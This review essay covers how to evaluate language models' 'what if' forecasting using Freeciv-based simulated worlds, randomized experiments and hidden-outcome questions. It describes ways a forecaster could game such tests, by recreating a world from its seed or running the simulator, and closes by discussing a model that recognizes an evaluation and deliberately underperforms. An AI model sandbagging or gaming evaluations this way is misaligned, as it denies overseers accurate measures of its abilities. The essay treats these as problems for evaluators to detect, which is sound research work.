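Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built 474 small games in which a model asks questions to discover something hidden, such as a secret number. They tested what happens when the game changes in several ways:

| Model | Normal game | Same game with a new story | Irrelevant text added | One observation corrected |
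| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 43.3% | 40.3% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5% | 44.0% | 44.2% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 47.0% | 42.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 74.2% | 69.1% | 70.3% | 57.6% |

The new story might turn the points of a network into patients who infect each other. Changing the story made little difference to most models, which fits the tic-tac-toe result.

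In the last column, which Fan and colleagues call "counterfactual revision", the game gives a false answer to the model's second question and corrects it on the next turn. The rules and the hidden answer stay the same. The drop of 5 to 17 points therefore shows that models have trouble taking back a false belief, not how they would cope with altered rules. It still matters for "what if" forecasts, which require a forecaster to change one fact, follow its consequences and leave everything else alone. Measuring how much of the drop comes from the interruption itself would also require games in which the correction concerns something irrelevant.

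The models were also bad at identifying which facts matter. When they were given all the evidence and asked what was unnecessary, they discarded 62–83% of it. Gemini-3.1-pro's success rate then fell from 71% to 49%.

### Running the program

A forecaster with the simulator and the saved game can make the change, run 100 rollouts and report the frequency instead of forecasting. The result will typically be within about 5 percentage points of the true probability. Doing this is a useful skill, but a good score then shows only that the forecaster can operate the program.

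Anyone can download Freeciv, so withholding the save may not stop a forecaster from recreating the world. *ForecastBench-Sim* heads its sample report "Game ID: seed5" and describes this as the game's seed. An AI agent that could install software might be able to recreate the world from that seed if it also knew the version and settings. The evaluator should remove such labels, block internet access and record which tools the forecaster uses.

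The tester can also secretly change a number in her own copy of the program, such as the cost of research, and leave evidence of the change in the report. If the forecasts match rollouts of the public version better than rollouts of her changed version, the forecaster probably ran the public version or remembered its rules.

A forecaster that writes a simulation from the report alone has to work out how the world behaves. When GPT-5.6 Sol did this in CivWorldBench, its predictions of effects improved, but its ordinary numerical forecasts got worse, and their advantage over the trend line fell from about 34% to 26%. Perhaps its program made similar mistakes in both branches, which would partly cancel when one branch is subtracted from the other.

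### Guessing why the evaluator asked

Evaluators tend to choose interventions that have an effect. If 36 of the 40 interventions in a test make a civilization richer, a forecaster who always answers "richer" gets the direction right 90% of the time.

Drawing interventions at random from a long list and including opposites, such as taking gold away as well as giving it, both help. The evaluator can also balance the test against intuition by showing a separate model only the wording of each intervention and asking it to guess the direction of the effect. She then keeps equal numbers of interventions that the model guessed right and wrong, so a forecaster who relies on the wording in the same way will be right about half the time. She needs fresh rollouts to score the real forecasters, because some effects will have looked surprising in the first rollouts only by chance.

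Some surprising effects occur naturally. For example, learning The Republic can make a Freeciv civilization poorer at first if its government falls into anarchy before the republic begins.

### Two rulesets and two interventions

One design can separate several of these explanations. Suppose that under the familiar rules, founding a republic raises a civilization's chance of ending rich by 20 percentage points, and building temples has no effect. The evaluator alters the program so that temples attract pilgrims who pay tolls, and republics earn no more than other governments. Under the new rules, building temples raises the chance by 20 points and founding a republic has no effect.

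She asks for forecasts with and without each intervention, under both sets of rules. Here are the effects that different forecasters would predict, in percentage points:

| | Republic, familiar rules | Temples, familiar rules | Republic, altered rules | Temples, altered rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True effect | +20 | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| Causal reasoner | +20 | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| Trend-follower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
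| Rule-memoriser | +20 | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| Assumes every change matters | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

The three forecasters other than the causal reasoner are each wrong by 20 points in two of the four cases. They therefore have the same average squared error, 0.02, and we can distinguish them only by their pattern of answers. The rule-memoriser would get a perfect score on a test with only the familiar rules, and the forecaster who thinks everything matters would get one on a test with only effective interventions.

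Real forecasters will fall somewhere in between. One who predicts +10 for both interventions under the altered rules has partly adjusted to them.

As with the invented economy, the world report should let forecasters work out the altered rules without stating them. If it shows the treasuries of earlier civilizations that built temples, forecasters can copy the average effect. A harder version would show in one place that temples attract pilgrims and in another that pilgrims pay tolls, so that forecasters have to combine the two facts.

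The evaluator also has to confirm that the inert intervention is inert, by checking that its average effect over many paired rollouts is close to zero. Even the trivial edits in CivWorldBench changed about 44% of the outcomes that Li and colleagues compared, because an edit can shift the random numbers that follow.

Freeciv already has some material for such a test. In the standard program, several of the computer players' personality traits had little or no effect until Li and colleagues modified the code. A change such as "this leader becomes far more aggressive" sounds important, but it may alter almost nothing in the standard version and a good deal in the modified one.

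### Asking for reasons

Forecasters can give good explanations and still make bad predictions, so asking them why they expect an effect, though simpler, may not show whether they understand its causes. In one part of *SciGame*, GPT-5.6 Terra's explanations scored 0.82 out of 1 while its predictions scored 0.06. A language model graded the explanations and may have been too generous.

Asking for predictions along the way is better, because the evaluator can check them. Li and colleagues had models forecast the state of the game at several points before the final date. In 5–10% of cases, the final answer beat the trend line although the intermediate forecasts didn't. Some of these answers were probably right by luck, and an evaluator who scored only the final answer would have counted them as successes.

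### When a poor score isn't the forecaster's fault

A forecaster may understand the causes and still score badly, most obviously because of noise. Li and colleagues ran each branch only once in their basic worlds, and they estimate that even someone who knew every effect exactly would therefore get a capture score of only about 0.39 out of 1.

Sometimes the evidence is too thin to identify causes. The models also had to rank civilizations by traits such as aggression. GPT-5.6 Sol put 56% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A statistical model using 33 measures of the civilizations' behaviour did only slightly better, at 59%. Li and colleagues dropped questions about illness because illness changes the size of cities but never appears in the reports.

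The way an evaluator records outcomes can also make good forecasts look bad. When Li and colleagues saved the game every ten turns, they missed treasuries that briefly fell to zero. On these questions, even forecasts made by re-running the game did worse than the base rate, scoring −0.43 on a scale where the base rate scores 0. Saving every turn raised the score to +0.29.

Some models fail to answer in the required format. Nemotron 3 Ultra got 43% of directions right when missing answers counted as wrong, but 64% right among the cases where it predicted a change.

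To find out what went wrong, the evaluator can re-run the world from the complete save and give a well-equipped forecaster the ordinary report. If the re-runs differ widely, the outcome is largely unpredictable. If they agree but nobody can predict them from the report, the report probably leaves out something important. If the well-equipped forecaster succeeds where others fail, the report contained enough information, and the others lacked either knowledge or the ability to use it.

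## Does what is measured in a simulated world hold in the real one?

Someone who can predict how a republic affects a Freeciv treasury may still be bad at predicting how a new tax affects a real country. Simulated worlds leave out much of what makes real "what if" questions hard, and researchers have measured the effects of only a few of these omissions.

### What the game leaves out

Freeciv has the same rules at turn 270 as at turn 60, whereas a real parliament can rewrite the tax law during the period a forecast covers. Freeciv players also choose from a fixed list of actions. They can found a city or declare war, but they can't invent a central bank or a technology that the programmers left out. Someone forecasting the effects of a real drought has to allow for relief schemes that don't exist yet.

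The simulated opponents are also simpler than people. A rule-based player that leaves its capital unguarded once will probably do it again, but a person who lost a capital that way would be more careful. Lee, Merrill and Karger warn in *ForecastBench-Sim* that forecasting skill in their games may not transfer to worlds with human-like opponents who adapt.

A game records its outcome as a number in a file, but for real events somebody has to decide what counts as a strike or a ceasefire, and people disagree. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues) started with 1,499 questions about real events and dropped 82 because of mismatched dates, ambiguous wording or similar defects.

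Forecasters given world reports also don't have to find their own evidence, and this can change which model scores best. When the models in Liptay and colleagues' test did their own research, Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower, and so better, Brier score than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.131 against 0.143). When both received the same prepared summaries, Gemini did better (0.141 against 0.153). A test built on world reports resembles the version with summaries, so it could rank two models in the wrong order for someone who wants a forecaster that does its own research.

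### Do the same models do well in both?

ForecastBench, a test of forecasts about real events, comes from the same institute as ForecastBench-Sim. Lee, Merrill and Karger compared how 30 models ranked on the two tests. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order is the same, 0 means that the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. These are the correlations for the yes-or-no questions about each turn:

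| Turn | 90 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 210 | 240 | 270 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with ForecastBench | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

With only 30 models, the overall correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The models' forecasts for turn 210 were worse than always answering 50%, so their ranking on that turn may depend mostly on how a few wars went. The low correlation for that turn may therefore have little to do with the difference between games and reality.

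General capability could explain most of the overall correlation. ForecastBench-Sim scores correlate at 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests of language models, and ForecastBench scores correlate with it at 0.68. If capability were all that the two forecasting tests had in common, their scores should correlate at roughly 0.48 × 0.68, or 0.33, though the figures come from slightly different sets of models. For turn 90, the same calculation gives 0.43, compared with the observed 0.63. So some additional skill may carry over at short range, perhaps extending a trend.

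The comparison also covers only part of ForecastBench, because Lee, Merrill and Karger used only its "dataset" questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), a program generates these from records such as share prices, while the test's "market" questions come from forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events.

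Most importantly, these correlations concern unaltered worlds, so we can't assume that a model that correctly predicts the effect of a republic will also predict the effect of a real policy. Even within one real experiment, a model that reproduces people's answers well may predict the effects of interventions badly. In the climate experiment described earlier, Li and Ji found almost no relationship between how closely a model reproduced people's answers in a country and how well it predicted the interventions' effects there (rank correlation 0.10). They found no consistent relationship in two further experiments either, although all three of their models were small and old.

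### A finding that carried over

A finding about how forecasters go wrong can carry over to reality even if their ranking doesn't. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger compared 28 models' scores on the capabilities index with the CRPS of their numerical forecasts in Freeciv. More capable models tended to make better forecasts for turn 90 (rank correlation +0.67) but worse ones for turn 270 (−0.42).

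Most of the problem was at the upper end of their forecasts. Suppose a treasury holds 250 gold at turn 60 and doubles every 30 turns. At that rate it would hold 32,000 by turn 270. A capable model detects the pattern and raises its 90th-percentile forecast, but leaves the lower end about where it was. If a war then ruins the civilization, the CRPS penalizes the model for the whole distance between its 90th-percentile forecast and the nearly empty treasury.

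A strategy game has too many features to tell which one is responsible, so the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public health measure reduced transmission. The models saw 60 days of rising, unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Again, the more capable models did worse (−0.62). They did better (+0.61) when the numbers grew in a straight line before a sudden drop. A sudden drop therefore causes the problem only when the growth before it is explosive. The researchers didn't test explosive growth that never stops, but a model that extends the trend should do well in that case.

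They also compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model, before and after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Both the larger size and the further training increased the errors. The further training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

Merrill, Lee and Karger then looked for the same pattern in real records, again without telling the models what the numbers meant:

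| Records | Correlation between capability and accuracy at long range |
| --- | --- |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | −0.41 |
| Recent influenza seasons in US regions | +0.14 |

The influenza figure is consistent with no relationship. This supports the explanation, because the researchers named explosive growth as the trigger before testing either disease, and influenza rises much less steeply than severe measles outbreaks do.

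The evidence doesn't show how often capable models would fail in practice. The researchers chose the Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation records because they knew the growth had stopped. They didn't select measles outbreaks by severity, but growth was certain to stop there too, because measles cases rise and then fall every season. The results also depend somewhat on which questions and models are included. Without the treasury questions, the correlation for turn 270 in Freeciv shrinks to −0.26, and without the three models from the company Mistral, the measles correlation is about −0.2; either correlation could be due to chance.

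Threshold questions hide the problem completely. The researchers turned the numerical Freeciv forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts about whether a quantity would exceed its typical value. For the quantities that can collapse, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.50 when the yes-or-no forecasts were scored by Brier score, and −0.51 when the original numerical forecasts were scored by CRPS.

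Which score to rely on depends on the decision. On average, only 61% of outcomes at turn 270 fell below the models' 90th-percentile forecasts, when 90% should have. The more capable models came closer to 90%, so they were better at judging how often outcomes would exceed those forecasts, but the forecasts themselves were sometimes far too large. A hospital that only needs to know whether 500 beds will be enough might still prefer the more capable model, but one that orders supplies in proportion to the 90th-percentile forecast could waste a lot of money.

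Telling the models what the numbers measured helped in some cases. When they were given the country and starting date of a Covid-19 series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39, though they may have memorized the course of the epidemic. The added information made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize Brazil's prices in the late 1980s, but its forecast still continued the trend, with typical values about seven million times too high.

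Extending this finding to the real world required far weaker assumptions than extending a measure of forecasting skill would. To conclude that the best forecasters in Freeciv are the best elsewhere, we would have to assume that the game resembles reality in everything that affects the ranking. Merrill, Lee and Karger only needed real data to contain the same kind of curve, and they could check that immediately. Researchers can test other findings from simulated worlds on real data in the same way, including the finding that models predict the direction of an effect better than its size.

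### Forecasts of real experiments

Randomized experiments are the natural way to test whether such findings hold in the real world. The control group is like a baseline branch, the treated group is like an altered branch, and the many people in each group are like many rollouts.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to each version of a survey, then compared its answers between versions to get the predicted effects. These correlated strongly with the real effects, about as well as people's pooled forecasts did, but were systematically too large. Newer models showed the same weakness in Freeciv. On 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once, the correlations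 were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Published experiments are a poor test if their results were in the model's training data. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a study in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78% of 319 published field experiments, though it did worse on studies about gender or outside Western countries. Some of those correct answers could come from memorized results. Ashokkumar and colleagues checked for this using studies that were not published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlations remained high.

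Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, avoided most of this problem by using only results that first became public after each model's cut-off date. The models read the plans economists had registered before their experiments and forecast the effects without internet access. In one question, they had to forecast by how many percentage points a pricing scheme would change the chance that a shop visitor buys something. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

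Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome, so that effects on income and effects on test scores are comparable. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053. If people's monthly incomes had a standard deviation of $1,000, this would be an error of $53. Here are the average squared errors on the 21 papers that were recent enough for Astra:

| Forecast | Squared error | After removing sampling noise |
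| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

An experiment with a limited number of participants measures the true effect imprecisely, so the last column subtracts the square of each result's standard error. (It covers the 19 papers for which standard errors were available.)

The models' stated uncertainty was also roughly right. For five of the six models, ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained 75–83% of them. The tendency to exaggerate had nearly disappeared. Among the three newest models, a forecast 0.1 larger corresponded to a result about 0.09 larger.

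This is much better than models have done in Freeciv, where all eleven models in CivWorldBench predicted effects less accurately than a forecaster who always says that nothing will change. One possible reason is that Vivalt asked directly for the effect, while CivWorldBench subtracted one answer from another, which combines the random variation in both. Another is that the models have read a great deal of economics, whereas few people have written about what happens when someone makes a Freeciv leader more aggressive. A poor score on interventions in a game doesn't show that a model is poor at predicting the effects of real ones.

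Vivalt's results may be too favourable as a guide to policy in general, because economists register experiments on interventions they have reason to think will work and can assign at random. The models generated 14,103 questions from the plans, but Vivalt could match only a minority to results clear enough to score. The forecasts also tended to be better for longer plans. Results could have leaked to the models despite the cut-off dates, but the models still beat the average effect when the best-forecast half of the papers was excluded.

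We also can't learn much from an experiment on shoppers about what a government would do if its main rival resigned. Predicting what people will do may be harder than predicting what they will think. In the climate experiment, the correlation between people's beliefs and their actions was only 0.11. In one model's simulated answers, it was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. When Li and Ji reversed the persuasive message of an intervention, the model generally predicted less change in attitudes, as it should have, but its predictions about actions didn't shift in a consistent direction.

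No published study seems to test whether models that predict interventions well in a simulated world also predict real ones well. The six models in Vivalt's study would be too few, since even a rank correlation of 0.8 could easily be chance. But older models can forecast new results too, so a researcher could give both tests to 30 models. She should then check whether the interventional score predicts success with real experiments any better than general capability does.

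### Asking about the past again

New experiments take months or years, so researchers also ask models about past events while hiding what happened next. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of eleven analyses by Metaculus, cites a study that measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcome. So the model's training data has to end before the events, and its search tool must not return pages published later.

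Liptay and colleagues met both conditions with 1,417 questions first asked in October 2025. For each question, the models could search about 10,000 web pages saved at the time. But such a test works only until new models are trained on the answers. Claude Opus 4.7's training data runs to January 2026 and included some of the answers, so the researchers couldn't use that model. An evaluator with a strategy game can instead generate new worlds for each new model.

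Saving the web pages also lets researchers re-run the forecaster, but not the world. On 89 of 200 difficult questions, all eight attempts by Opus 4.6 were on the wrong side of 50%. Liptay and colleagues can't tell how many of these were bad forecasts and how many were good forecasts followed by surprising outcomes. In a simulated world, a hundred rollouts would show which were which.

Their questions do require forecasters to judge whether politicians mean what they say, which rule-based games don't. In October 2025 a union of Nigerian academics began a two-week warning strike, and its president said the next phase would be total. Opus 4.6 gave a 72% chance of a further strike. A more accurate system built by the researchers gave 30%, because the two sides had made progress on five of seven demands and the union usually allowed the government a few weeks' grace. The union suspended its strike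 and later signed an agreement.

Experienced forecasters reviewed 130 of the model's worst forecasts and found serious reasoning errors in 24. These included mishandling base rates and misjudging leaders' incentives or whether leaders would follow through on their plans.

Live questions avoid leaks because nobody knows the answers yet, but they can still leave it unclear who forecasts best. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, but it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this use of old predictions, though the firm has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts. Metaculus found its professional forecasters ahead of AI teams in four direct comparisons,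 but the latest dates from the second quarter of 2025.

The main kinds of test compare as follows:

| Test | Can it check a "what if" forecast? | What is realistic | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live questions | Only for the condition that comes true | Everything | Slow, and nobody can repeat the event |
| Past questions with later information hidden | Only for the condition that came true | Events and documents | Models may know the outcome |
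| Randomized experiments | Yes, for average effects | People and their behaviour | Covers only what researchers can assign |
| Calibrated simulations | Yes, within the simulation | Starting data | The assumed behaviour may be wrong |
| Strategy games | Yes, as often as needed | Long rivalries with many causes | Fixed rules and rule-based players |
| Replayed negotiations | Yes, as often as needed | Open-ended persuasion and promises | The players are language models |

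### What a high score would say about political strategy

A model that could predict how a parliament or a public would respond to any message or manoeuvre could be dangerous if misused. A high score on altered worlds would be a warning of such danger only if several other things were also true.

A score in a simulated world would be evidence of forecasting skill in the real one only if it came from understanding causes in the simulation, and if that understanding carried over to real people and institutions. An evaluator can establish the first condition fairly well with altered rules, inert interventions and the other controls described earlier. The evidence is weakest for the second, and Don Moore's doubt about whether forecasting skill transfers between fields applies to models as well. Good forecasts of real experiments would be better evidence, but mostly about individual consumers,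 workers and voters, and much less about party leaders.

Predicting the effects of given actions also differs from thinking of effective ones. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because another model can propose the actions and the forecaster can choose among them. Suppose someone has 100 possible messages, whose true effects on support for a law follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best of them would typically gain about 2.5 points. If the forecaster's predictions have a correlation of r with the true effects, its favourite message gains on average

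r × 2.5 points

A forecaster with a correlation of only 0.4 would therefore gain 1 point, enough to decide a close vote. So a middling score shouldn't reassure an evaluator if the model can choose from a long list.

Finally, the model or its user would have to carry out the plan. Forecasting doesn't require winning anyone's trust, keeping a story straight for months or responding when a journalist finds out. Plans with more steps also fail more often. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan succeeds about a third of the time. A high score is therefore a good reason to test a model directly for manipulation, with people who have agreed to take part, but it doesn't show that the model could manipulate a country's politics.

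### What a low score would say

A low score is weak evidence that a model is safe. The model may lack only the right tools, as GPT-5.6 Sol apparently did in CivWorldBench, or it may know much more about people than about Freeciv. Someone can also manipulate people whose reactions they can't predict, by sending them 100 messages and repeating the ones that work.

A model might also recognize the test and deliberately score badly. The sample report in ForecastBench-Sim begins with the words "WORLD REPORT" and a game number, so a model could easily infer that it is being evaluated. A low score therefore gives at most a lower limit on the model's ability, whereas consistently high scores across many worlds require either the necessary skill or access to the answers.

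An evaluator who controls the simulation can look for this by writing two worlds with the same equations, one in which a plant disease spreads between farms and one in which a rumour spreads between voters. A model that predicts the effects of interventions well on the farms but badly among the voters may be hiding what it can do. It may also be confused by the labels, as the researchers in Ground Truth were, so the gap is a reason to investigate, not proof of deception. Forecasts that are wrong much more often than guesses would be are also suspicious, though a mistaken theory could produce them too. Neither check would catch a model that predicts no effect in both worlds, because a model that knows nothing could give the same answers.
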